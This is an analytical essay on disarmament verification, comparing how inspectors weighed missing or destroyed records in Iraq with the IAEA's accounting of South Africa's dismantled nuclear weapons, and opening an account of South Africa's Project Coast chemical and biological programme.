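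In the television transcript, Aziz interrupts to ask whether Butler has any evidence against Iraq's claim. Butler answers that UNSCOM's job is to verify the claim: "We are not a prosecutor or inquisitor." Aziz replies that Butler is an inquisitor, because he tells the Council whether Iraq is guilty. Aziz said that 260 teams had carried out 2,522 inspections over seven years, and asked what they had found that contradicted Iraq's declarations.

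Butler was right about the rules, and he could answer that last question by pointing to the false declarations that UNSCOM had exposed. But Aziz had identified a real problem, which was that Iraq could not know how much evidence would be enough. UNSCOM had drawn up a list of priority issues in June, and it later conceded that settling all of them would still not amount to a full accounting. Aziz also complained that the Council had not eased sanctions by even 1 per cent in return for what Iraq had done, so Iraq had little reason to do more.

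Aziz was demanding that UNSCOM prove its case, but he weakened his own the same evening by withholding a document that UNSCOM needed to check it. Inspectors had found the document, an air force paper on chemical bombs, in July. When Butler asked for it, Aziz said that Iraq would never hand it over, because it concerned the war with Iran and was none of UNSCOM's business.

### How much a missing record should count

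Aziz and Butler disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a stock of weapons is either gone or hidden, and let *E* be some piece of evidence. Then

*P(gone | E) = P(E | gone) × P(gone) ÷ [P(E | gone) × P(gone) + P(E | hidden) × P(hidden)]*

*P(gone)* is the prior, or the belief held before seeing the evidence. *P(E | gone)* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the weapons are gone. The numbers below are invented.

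An observer starts with a 0.5 probability that the owner destroyed its stock. The owner says that it did, and that it kept no records. If the probability of missing records is the same whether or not the stock was destroyed, say 0.9, the updated probability is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45), which is still 0.5.

Now suppose the owner produces a record made by independent witnesses. The chance of such a record is 0.8 if the stock is gone and only 0.05 if it is hidden, because the owner would have to fool or bribe the witnesses. Belief that the stock is gone rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.025), or 0.94.

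If the observer has caught the owner lying and now starts with a 0.2 probability that the weapons were destroyed, the same record raises that probability to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.8. One chance in five remains that the weapons are hidden, even though the record is as good as before. To get back to 0.94, the observer would need a record four times as hard to fake, with a 0.0125 chance of appearing if the weapons are hidden, instead of 0.05.

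The same formula applies to failed searches. Suppose inspectors would miss a large hidden stock 30 per cent of the time and a small one 90 per cent of the time.

| Evidence | Chance if gone | Chance if hidden | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Witnessed record | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Witnessed record, after a proven lie | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
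| Searches find no large stock, after a proven lie | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Searches find no small stock, after a proven lie | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Aziz's 2,522 inspections should therefore have counted as evidence, but mostly against a large arsenal. A month after the invasion began, *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) similarly argued that more than 2,000 inspections without finding a hidden store should have raised confidence that Iraq had not hidden large amounts.

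The first row makes Iraq look more credible than it should. It applies to an owner whom nobody expected to keep records or invite witnesses, but the Security Council had ordered Iraq to destroy its weapons in front of inspectors. Suppose that, under such an order, an honest owner would lack a witnessed record 20 per cent of the time and an owner hiding weapons would lack one 95 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with a 0.5 probability that the owner is honest, and sees no witnessed record, should then lower it to about 0.17, even before anyone catches the owner in a lie.

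The formula also assumes that lying affects only the prior. But if the owner has forged evidence before, as Iraq did with its debris, that also weakens the owner's papers and its soldiers' testimony, because such evidence becomes more likely to turn up even if the weapons are hidden. Forgery weakens evidence from outside witnesses much less.

### From sanctions to war

Each open question helped to keep the ban on Iraqi oil exports in place. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other goods, and the Iraq Survey Group credits this with rescuing the economy from terminal decline. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), a study based on Iraqi, American and UN records, argues that there were at least two chances after the war to hold Iraq to account while easing the humanitarian crisis. The missing evidence was therefore not the only cause of the hardship, since governments also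 chose how to respond to it.

On 5 August 1998, two days after the talks, Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM and called on the Council to lift the oil ban (Iraq Inquiry). It extended the suspension on 31 October, then reversed both decisions on 14 November and promised full cooperation. Butler reported on how well Iraq had kept that promise in a letter of 15 December (Butler (1998), in *The Iraq Crisis*). On 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The inspectors had left, and none returned to look for banned weapons for almost four years.

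When UNMOVIC arrived in November 2002, it inherited the old gaps and added new ones. Conetta lists about 20 missiles, 50 missile warheads and more than 18,000 other munitions, most of them empty, whose fate UNMOVIC considered unverified, along with quantities of the nerve agent VX and of growth media. UNMOVIC also reopened part of the missile count because it thought Iraq had not proved well enough that it had used 14 Scuds in tests. Iraq now said that the air force document showed fewer chemical bombs because it left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed, and UNMOVIC was still investigating this when the war stopped its work.

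Inspectors called a weapon "unaccounted for" when they could not say what had happened to it, whether or not Iraq still had it. In making the case for war, American officials treated signs of concealment as signs of weapons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the United Nations an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study found Powell had misread the conversation. Helfont explains that the Iraqi government gave the intercepted orders to clean up sites because it feared inspectors would mistake residue from an abandoned programme for evidence of an active one. Iraq was trying to comply, but its efforts looked the same as its earlier attempts to deceive.

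The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpile, and no sign of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. According to a count published by Time, 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis died in the war.

### Lies or missing witnesses

Perhaps Iraq's lies caused the disbelief, and witnesses would have made little difference. UNSCOM's history offers some support for this. Before August 1995 it had no witnesses to the secret destruction, yet it reported favourably on Iraq's compliance. Aziz said that Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, had investigated the destruction and closed the missile and chemical files that year. In August, however, UNSCOM's opinion of Iraq's honesty changed.

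But UNSCOM could be wrongly confident early on only because it was relying on Iraq's word. Its later judgements are a better test, because they all concern the same government with the same record of lying. In a passage on chemical weapons that Conetta quotes, UNSCOM said it had "a high degree of confidence" about what Iraq had physically presented to inspectors, including 56,000 munitions and 411 tonnes of chemical agents, but "a lesser degree of confidence" about what Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. UNSCOM still believed what its own inspectors had seen, despite Iraq's dishonesty.

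By 2004 the government that had lied was gone, and the Iraq Survey Group could question its officials in custody. The group still could not document the complete destruction of the biological weapons, and could account for only 132 of the 157 aerial bombs that Iraq had declared filling with biological agents. Some of its witnesses had reasons to lie, but the group would not have had to depend on witnesses at all if it had had a record made in 1991.

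Having inspectors witness the destruction would not have removed every doubt. UNSCOM had high confidence only about the items it had been shown, and Iraq's lies mattered most for the question of whether there were others. The secrecy and the lies are also hard to separate as causes, because Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret partly to cover up its first false declaration. If it had invited inspectors to watch in July 1991, it would have had to admit that lie after three months rather than after years.

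### Whether Washington would have invaded anyway

A harder objection is that the United States wanted a war and would have found a reason for one. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) reviews twenty years of scholarship and divides historians and political scientists into a security school and a hegemony school.

Security scholars such as Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis argue that President George W. Bush invaded Iraq mainly because he feared its weapons and its links to terrorists. They stress that his administration had made no serious move to overthrow Saddam before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that few analysts, even in countries that opposed the war, realised how few weapons Iraq had. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, on the blog Duck of Minerva, likewise argue that Washington's main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The WMD Commission, a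 US presidential commission, found no sign that intelligence agencies had distorted their evidence, and concluded that the analysts had reported what they believed but were "simply wrong".

Hegemony scholars answer that the weapons were mainly a pretext. Ahsan Butt argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for overwhelming power, and that Iraq was a convenient target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. He points out that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said on September 11, 2001, that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to show its strength. Others, including Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter, think Washington meant to spread democracy and so secure its dominance. Kaufmann argues in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that, whatever the motive, information that undermined Bush's case was available in 2002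 and 2003, but public debate failed to use it.

Each school has a weakness in its evidence. Security scholars rely on memoirs by officials and interviews with them, and those officials have a strong incentive to say they acted out of fear for the country. Hegemony scholars infer motives from long-held views about American power, but those views had existed for a decade without leading to an invasion. Stieb notes that both sides can see only a fraction of the government's documents. The schools also overlap, since an administration can both fear a country's weapons and welcome the chance to make an example of it.

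If the security school is right, better evidence of disarmament might have mattered a great deal. But even a perfect record of the 1991 destruction would have covered only the old weapons. By 2003 the US government also feared new ones, and no inspectors had been in Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002 to check whether it was making any. If the hegemony school is right, a perfect record would have left the motive for war in place, though it would have made the public case harder to argue.

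The nuclear programme comes closest to a test. The IAEA had accounted for it far better than UNSCOM could account for the other weapons, and in early 2003 its inspectors reported no substantiated evidence that Iraq had revived it. The invasion still began less than two weeks after their last report. This favours the hegemony school, or at least suggests that by then no inspector's finding was likely to prevent the war.

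A witnessed record would have been most likely to help in the 1990s, when the Security Council could still have lifted the sanctions and the inspectors were still in Iraq. Aziz doubted that it would have been enough even then. He told Butler that most Council members considered nuclear disarmament complete in 1998, but that the United States and Britain had used trivial remaining questions to keep the issue open. Aziz was not neutral, but Helfont also finds that by the mid-1990s the US government clearly wanted Saddam gone, which gave it little reason to accept evidence that would have helped him stay.

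## South Africa's nuclear weapons: bombs dismantled, records destroyed

South Africa also destroyed records before inspectors could ask for them. On 17 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the nuclear weapons programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told Parliament that the programme had existed. Even so, by September the IAEA had found South Africa's account consistent with the evidence. It could do so largely because officials had destroyed papers on how to build the bombs but kept papers that showed where the uranium had gone.

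### From the decision to the disclosure

South Africa had built six nuclear devices and had the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. All used a simple gun-type design, in which a propellant charge shoots one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to form a mass large enough to explode. Five of the six were weapons. South Africa kept the other, the oldest, for an underground test that would have shown other governments it had the bomb. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, and built the first device. Armscor, the state arms company, built the five weapons at a nearby site called Circle.

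According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, South Africa no longer needed the weapons by the end of the 1980s because the external threat had gone. Most of the dates below come from the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves the dismantling in principle |
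| 1 February 1990 | The AEC shuts the plant that made the bomb uranium |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Engineers start on the first bomb |
| 14 March to 6 September 1991 | Armscor returns the bomb uranium to the AEC |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
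| 30 October 1991 | South Africa gives the IAEA its list of nuclear material |
| 17 to 23 March 1993 | Officials destroy most of the programme's documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk discloses the programme |
| April to August 1993 | An IAEA team makes three visits to examine it |

South Africa has said that it fully dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty, but the last of the uranium went back to the AEC eight weeks after it joined. There is a larger disagreement about when the rest of the bombs were dismantled. Stumpf, who ran the process, says it was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer who was on the IAEA team in 1993, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that engineers broke the bombs up only that year. Until then, he writes, Armscor stored them intact but without uranium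 so that the government could return to the programme.

If Kelley is right, South Africa kept most of the pieces of six bombs in storage for its first twenty months in the treaty. The pieces were harmless without uranium, which the IAEA was checking from November 1991. To rebuild the bombs, the government would have had to take that uranium back, and inspectors would probably have noticed.

*South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by ISIS, a research institute in Washington, includes Stumpf's explanation for the government's silence in 1991. He says the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and that the country's political strife made an admission difficult.

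The law did not require de Klerk to disclose the weapons programme, but he was under a good deal of pressure to do so. Soon after they arrived, the inspectors suspected a weapons programme because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Perricos recalls in the PNNL conversations that the stock was too large to be explained by the country's research reactor. He was relieved when de Klerk spoke, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to disclose the programme itself. Newspapers had also reported the stock. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, charged that the government might have hidden some weapon-grade uranium from the inspectors. De Klerk complained in his speech that such charges were beginning to take on "the dimensions of a campaign".

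### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), a summary written as the inspections began, reports South Africa's claim that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, including drawings and computer software. But in April 1993 the IAEA's team found that South Africa still had bomb parts, photographs, drawings and logbooks.

| Item | What happened to it |
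|---|---|
| Design and manufacturing papers | Officials destroyed most of them by 23 March 1993 |
| Software for weapon-testing equipment | South Africa said it had destroyed it |
| Sensitive bomb parts | Engineers destroyed or damaged them, but kept some remains |
| Logbooks showing how each bomb was built | South Africa kept them for the inspectors |
| Dismantling records for the uranium parts | South Africa kept them, in detail |
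| Dismantling records for other parts of the weapons | South Africa kept brief handwritten lists |
| Dismantling records for the test device and early experimental devices | South Africa made none |
| Records of enriched uranium moving between the AEC and Armscor | South Africa kept them |
| Records of natural and depleted uranium sent to the programme | South Africa made none |
| Operating records and accounts of the enrichment plants | South Africa kept them, some from the mid-1970s |
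| Shipping papers for imported uranium | The AEC withheld them to protect its suppliers |

It is less clear what happened to the policy papers. Kelley writes that the programme's documents ranged from technical drawings to government policy, and de Klerk's order covered documents relating to the programme in general. But the IAEA's team used official documents and interviews to reconstruct when the government made its main decisions, so some policy papers must have survived into 1993.

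The destruction was also less systematic than the order suggests. Engineers at Circle did most of it and concentrated on the hardware. According to Kelley, they paid little attention to computer programs or the AEC's files. They rewrote some documents without the classified parts so that the knowledge could be used commercially. One drawing of equipment for an implosion bomb, a more advanced design that South Africa never built, appeared in a sales brochure for a milling machine.

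The IAEA reported when de Klerk gave the order but not why. The obvious reason is concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, since anyone with the drawings would have a tested guide to making a bomb. The dismantling plan de Klerk approved in July 1990 already included destroying the design information, so officials did not come up with the idea in the week before his speech. Concern about proliferation is a weaker explanation for destroying papers about policy or purchasing. South Africa had bought equipment abroad in breach of international sanctions, and it would not let the inspectors investigate its suppliers because people and companies in the country might face prosecution. Fear of prosecution may have been a second motive for destroying papers, though there is no direct evidence of this.

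The inspectors agreed with the South Africans that the designs should be destroyed. They recommended destroying any remaining part, photograph or drawing that could reveal important dimensions. They wanted each part left so that nobody could measure it, recognise its purpose, or restore it faster or more cheaply than making a new one. They also asked South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case questions arose, and then destroy it. Perricos recalls following trucks full of paper into the desert and burning it. "You can't guarantee there are no records," he says of possible copies, but he did not want the known ones to survive.

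Iraq said it had no records, and inspectors later found some. In South Africa, inspectors saw at least part of the archive before it was destroyed. They read the logbooks, compared them with the parts and then helped to burn the logbooks. Kelley writes that Circle had preserved the manufacturing papers for each bomb so that outsiders such as the IAEA would have tangible evidence of a programme that no longer existed.

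De Klerk also appointed an independent auditor, whom Kelley identifies as Wynand Mouton, a respected South African physicist. Stumpf says that Mouton audited "the entire process". But according to Kelley, Mouton largely confined himself to checking that the enriched uranium was removed from the bombs and returned to the AEC, which seems to have been done well. In Kelley's account, Mouton did not oversee the destruction of the technical papers or of the other bomb components, which Kelley calls haphazard. Kelley's version is probably closer to what happened, because he had examined what was left and had less reason than Stumpf to defend the process.

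Mouton was not an outside inspector in the IAEA's sense, since the head of the government that owned the bombs had chosen him to check a secret programme. But he watched the most important step as it happened, because a bomb casing can't work as a nuclear weapon without uranium.

### Balancing the uranium

The IAEA began checking South Africa's uranium in November 1991, sixteen months before the country admitted that it had built nuclear bombs. The harder part was finding out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had made.

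An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, and the plant divides the uranium into a small stream with more and a large stream with less, called depleted uranium. So the inspectors could draw up a balance:

*U-235 fed in = U-235 in enriched uranium + U-235 in depleted uranium + losses*

If the right-hand side is too small, some uranium may be missing. But most of the U-235 can be in the depleted stream, where nobody has much reason to measure it carefully.

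Suppose a plant takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 1,420 kilograms of U-235, and makes 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, containing 360 kilograms of U-235. If there are no losses, the other 1,060 kilograms of U-235 must be in the depleted uranium. An error of only 5 per cent in measuring that U-235 comes to 53 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb. ISIS estimates that South Africa's first bomb contained about 55 kilograms of uranium. The plant's figures are invented, except that 400 kilograms is close to ISIS's estimate of how much uranium South Africa enriched above 80 per cent.

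The real plant had this problem. Stumpf says that its depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more U-235 than the bomb material did. Because the depleted uranium was worth so little, the AEC had neither mixed the contents of the cylinders to make them uniform nor analysed them accurately enough for inspectors. Managers had also been unwilling to stop production to measure the uranium still inside the machinery. The AEC had drawn up yearly figures for missing material for its financial accounts, but the IAEA left them out of its calculation because they were too uncertain.

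South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant, where it had made the uranium for its bombs. The team said these were not enough, and also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that made fuel for power stations, and details of imported uranium. IAEA rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but it had kept about fifteen years of them. Without them, the team could not have reconstructed the production history. The team checked some records at random and then looked closely at the periods when output had risen or fallen.

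The inspectors also had to consider whether the records were forgeries. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but let the team take samples. According to PNNL, laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the ink and paper and all found that the records were as old as they appeared to be. One inspector reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator. He recalls that he came to recognise the habits of the people who had kept the logs, which he did not think anyone could fake.

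The team then asked how much bomb uranium the plant could have made. ISIS estimates that it could have produced about 60 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year. The plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, except for almost two years from August 1979, after the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant. Roughly ten years at 60 kilograms a year would be 600 kilograms, 50 per cent more than ISIS thinks the plant made. ISIS explains that the plant also spent time producing reactor fuel. That is a good explanation, but the difference is enough for three or four bombs, so the inspectors needed detailed records of what the plant had been doing and when.

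In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the U-235 balances of both enrichment plants. It thought poor measurement of the depleted uranium might explain the discrepancy at the pilot plant. Team members made four more visits and went back through the records, including those for periods when the pilot plant had been shut down. South Africa supplied copies of several thousand operating records, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. The inspectors also tried to estimate how much uranium was in the waste, which filled thousands of drums on a hill. Perricos remembers that cobras and pythons among the drums made it difficult to take a random sample.

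By September 1993 the agency said this work had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. Allowing for the normal uncertainties in old records, it thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 balance was consistent with the uranium fed in, and that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. It had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant, which it had given lower priority because the plant was designed to make fuel not enriched enough for a bomb.

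Neither of the IAEA's reports gives any discrepancy in kilograms, before or after the extra work, so readers have to trust the agency's judgement that what remained was small. This is a weakness in the public evidence, because a figure in kilograms would show whether the uncertainty was closer to a twentieth of a bomb or to a whole one.

### Matching parts to bombs

After de Klerk disclosed the programme, the inspectors could trace the uranium through it. They compared the AEC's records of what it had sent to Armscor with records of what Armscor had returned. The dismantling records for the uranium parts were detailed enough to check against the AEC's accounts. The IAEA concluded that all the highly enriched uranium used in the weapons programme was back at the AEC by the time the inspection agreement took effect.

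They did something similar for the rest of each bomb. South Africa had kept important parts, and the logbooks recorded which numbered part had gone into which bomb. Perricos recalls spending about four days in a vault with a colleague, checking the numbers against the papers. Most of the papers were in Afrikaans, which Perricos could not read, so he had chosen a Norwegian who had lived in Belgium and knew Dutch, a closely related language. The numbers matched the records. This was stronger evidence than unmarked metal would have been, much as engine numbers had helped with Iraq's missiles, although in this case South Africa had supplied both the parts and the list.

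South Africa would not let most of the team see the bomb designs, and the IAEA did not want to spread them. Kelley writes that he was the agency's only employee with the necessary clearance from a nuclear-armed state. A Russian contractor helped with some of the assessment in June. Kelley gave the agency's director general a summary of his findings without the design details, so even the IAEA had to take part of the technical judgement on trust. The team could not ask about foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Otherwise, it had wide access to people and interviewed the main figures at each site.

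The inspectors visited laboratories, vaults, explosives ranges and a disused coal mine where the army had once stored the first device. Near Potchefstroom they found a small test bunker they had not known about, which Circle's engineers had used for implosion experiments. They took a fragment of metal from the site, and a laboratory unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. According to Kelley, the team questioned the South Africans without telling them about the uranium. The South Africans said that Circle had made the metal parts for the experiment on the same lathes it had used for bomb uranium, which explained the traces.

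The inspectors had received worse answers before the disclosure. In 1992 they asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf later revealed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of its two nuclear test shafts at the site. This was probably the same building, so the inspectors may have been standing on top of the shaft. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of nuclear tests there, which was correct, since South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977 without testing anything.

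On the same visits, the AEC showed them Building 5000 at Pelindaba and described it as an abandoned laboratory that its reactor group had used for general nuclear experiments. According to ISIS, scientists had briefly produced a chain reaction there with the uranium for the first bomb, to check that the design would work. The IAEA had learned of the building from Western intelligence. Despite its policy of openness, South Africa gave explanations for more than a year that left out the weapons work.

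In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the two shafts at Vastrap, 385 and 216 metres deep, with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. The IAEA and South Africa had agreed that the work would count as successful if reopening the shafts was harder or more expensive than drilling new ones. Perricos recalls that the air force had the wrong coordinates and at first could not find the site.

The agency said that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme" and that it had found "no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" that South Africa had not made useless or converted to other purposes. It did not say that it had proved there were none. According to South African History Online, technical work continued into 1994, and on 19 August the IAEA confirmed that it had verified the dismantling of the six finished devices and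 the unfinished seventh.

### Hidden uranium and missing history

The ANC's charge was about hidden uranium, so the IAEA's accounts are directly relevant. If ISIS's estimates are right, seven bombs would have needed about 385 kilograms of uranium, nearly all that the plant enriched above 80 per cent. An eighth bomb would have needed another 55 kilograms. For South Africa to have hidden that much, its figure for total production would have to be wrong by about an eighth, without the error showing up in the U-235 balance, the estimate of the plant's capacity or the tests on the paper.

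That is unlikely but not impossible. All three checks relied partly on South African records, so they were not fully independent, and the agency did not publish the remaining discrepancy. A few kilograms of uranium could easily go undetected, given the uncertainty about fifteen years of production. That would not be enough for a bomb of South Africa's design, although a more efficient implosion bomb needs less.

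ISIS reported in May 1994 that the ANC was still raising questions, not all of them about nuclear material. Roger Jardine, the ANC's coordinator for science policy, rejected the official story that South Africa had built the bombs only to make Western governments intervene if it was losing a war. Like many ANC members, he believed that the apartheid government would have used the bombs on black Africans. Accounting for the uranium cannot settle that question, because the bombs would have contained the same amount whatever the government meant to do with them.

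In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, the archivist Harris asks questions of this second kind: whether Armscor was preparing warheads for missiles, why South Africa reopened the test site in the 1980s, how it protected its workers, and what damage it did to the environment. He also asks whether the government gave up the bombs because it feared that a democratically elected black government would inherit them. Harris accepts that some information must stay secret because terrorists could use it, but argues that this does not justify withholding everything.

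People who took part have answered some of his questions. Stumpf says officials went back to the test shafts in 1987 because an underground test was still the last stage of the government's strategy. Kelley says that Armscor's leaders wanted an advanced warhead for the missiles they were building and had a new laboratory built for the work, but that the weapon programme there never really started. Without the files, historians can often check these answers only by comparing one participant's memory with another's.

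Kelley and Stumpf disagree about how well the programme went. Stumpf says that after the end of 1982 the bombs followed "at an orderly pace". Kelley says that engineers found a serious safety defect in about 1982 and did not finish a usable weapon for years, completing most of them in 1988 and 1989. The IAEA's chronology fits Kelley's account better, because it lists one device in 1982 and the next four between 1987 and 1989. The disagreement matters a great deal for deciding whether the bombs ever deterred anyone, but it does not affect whether they are gone.

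Most of the evidence behind the inspectors' own findings is gone too. Kelley explains that outsiders had largely directed the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, and that in South Africa the agency was determined to keep control of its findings. It held its team's notes and photographs centrally and did not share them with member states. Perricos says that his notes went into the director general's safe and that he has no idea what became of them. Kelley writes that when officials looked for the team's detailed records in 2004, they found almost none. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them in 2009. The agency's published conclusions survive, but nobody can now repeat the comparison of parts and logbooks that supported them, because South Africa had burned its own copy of the records on the inspectors' advice.

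Kelley also worries about magnets that Circle was making in 1993. Their size and strength made them suitable for uranium centrifuges, the machines that most countries now use for enrichment. He thinks this work may have helped the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran. He does not claim to have proved it, but South Africa's engineers still had their knowledge after the drawings were burned, and some of them needed new jobs.

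### Why inspectors believed South Africa

Most of the IAEA's team came from the group that had been inspecting Iraq's nuclear programme for almost two years. Kelley recalls that they expected the South Africans to lie and obstruct them, while the South Africans had watched inspectors demolish buildings in Iraq and did not want the same treatment. Both sides relaxed within a day or two. Many of the same inspectors were suspicious in Iraq and satisfied in South Africa, so their temperament cannot explain the difference.

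The surviving records were probably the most important reason. The IAEA had detailed records of the highly enriched uranium that went into the weapons programme, and it concluded that all of it had come back. It had no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went in, because the South Africans had regarded this as ordinary metal, so it could say only that nothing suggested that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for. The team, the government and the degree of access were the same for both, but the conclusion was firmer where there were records. The comparison is imperfect, because natural and depleted uranium cannot replace the enriched uranium in a gun-type bomb, so the inspectors had less reason to press for a precise answer.

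The effect of open access is harder to isolate, because the inspectors could read the records only if South Africa let them. Stumpf describes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Perricos, who remembers the offer without the last two words, considers access the most important thing. He says that inspectors can accept some gaps when a country is transparent. At Potchefstroom, access let the inspectors test a place that was new to them and then question the people who had worked there. But access without candour had limits. In 1992 the inspectors entered both Vastrap and Building 5000 and did not get a full explanation of either.

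The IAEA had found no evidence of gaps in the uranium inventory six months before de Klerk's disclosure, so the disclosure cannot explain the agency's confidence in the inventory as a whole. The discrepancy later shrank mainly because of the plant's old records and talks with AEC staff. Some of those talks took place after the speech, when the staff may have spoken more freely. But the disclosure was indispensable for accounting for the weapons themselves, because nobody could have matched parts to bombs while the government refused to admit that any bombs had existed.

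It also mattered that South Africa had declared the uranium. Its officials had misled the inspectors about what two buildings were for, but when the truth came out, the inspectors did not find more uranium than they had been told about. South Africa's corrections explained a stock that the inspectors had already counted and had suspected was for bombs. Iraq's corrections, by contrast, kept revealing weapons or materials that its earlier declarations had left out.

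The IAEA published its main findings in September 1993, before the first democratic elections in April 1994, so the change of government cannot explain them. The prospect of the change did have an effect, since Kelley says that the outgoing government thought an independent review prudent before it lost power. After the elections, the ANC, which had accused the old government of hiding uranium, ran the state and could question its officials. Its ministers had good reason to expose any hidden stock. In 2004 IAEA inspectors revisited the main sites and found that the old equipment had been dispersed to other industries. In 2010 the agency concluded that it had no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country. By then there had been better records, normal inspections and sixteen years under the new government in which someone might have talked, and it is not possible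 to say how much each contributed to the conclusion.

South Africa's motives also made its claim easier to believe. The war in Angola had ended in a ceasefire, and the government wanted the trade and recognition that joining the treaty could help bring. Harris suspected that it also wanted to keep the bombs from a black government. If so, it would have wanted the weapons gone before the election, and would have had good reason to make sure that nobody could easily build them again.

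## South Africa's chemical and biological programme: destruction that no outsider checked

While giving up its nuclear bombs, South Africa also closed a secret chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast. International inspectors verified only the nuclear part of this disarmament (Heinonen, 2016, *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*). (South Africa also scrapped a ballistic missile programme, and an analyst quoted by IPS News says the destruction of the last engines was verified.) Nobody has been able to show what happened to almost three tonnes of drugs and chemical agents from Project Coast, or to its collection of bacteria.

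### A programme that depended on one man

The South African military started Project Coast in 1981 and hid it behind front companies. Delta G Scientific made chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on poisons and bacteria. In *Project Coast*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Gould and Folb (2002) conclude that the military mainly wanted agents for controlling crowds and for assassinations. They found no evidence of large-scale production of any chemical weapon except tear gas. But Delta G made about a tonne each of two street drugs, the sedative methaqualone (Mandrax) and MDMA (ecstasy). Witnesses said the methaqualone was for crowd control, but Gould and Folb do not think this explains such quantities.

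Roodeplaat's work was smaller in scale but more sinister. *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, a 1998 report by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, includes in its evidence a list of poisons that the laboratory's head of research had supplied. Among them were anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum in milk.

Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran the project and reported to a committee of senior officers. The military's surgeon-general, Daniel Knobel, was responsible for managing it but admitted he did not understand the science. He also testified that the committee had not wanted to know the details of Basson's work. The committee later had to rely on Basson to tell it whether the stocks and files were gone.

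### Drums in the sea

In January 1993 Knobel briefed the defence minister, Eugene Louw, who ordered the military to stop work on incapacitating agents and destroy its stocks. A week later South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Louw's order sensibly required a police officer to supervise the destruction and the chief of the defence force to keep samples until a police laboratory had tested them.

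On 29 January Basson told the committee that an air force plane had dropped the drums into the sea off Cape Agulhas, at the southern tip of Africa. He said the police had not wanted to be involved, so Commandant De Bruyn, from the counter-intelligence division of Military Intelligence, had supervised instead. He added that American satellites had confirmed the flight. Gould and Folb reply that the United States keeps such information highly classified, so Basson could not have known this, and that no satellite could have shown what was in the drums.

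Officials drew up a certificate of destruction only on 30 March, two months after the dumping, which the certificate dates to 27 January. Basson had told the committee that De Bruyn took samples at random, but according to the certificate, Military Intelligence had preferred not to take any because sampling might attract attention. Major-General Verbeek gave the same reason for not testing the contents.

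Also on 30 March, Basson gave De Bruyn three samples and told him they came from the day of the dumping. The police laboratory received four samples in May. It identified methaqualone, MDMA, cocaine and a chemical relative of BZ, a drug that incapacitates people by confusing them.

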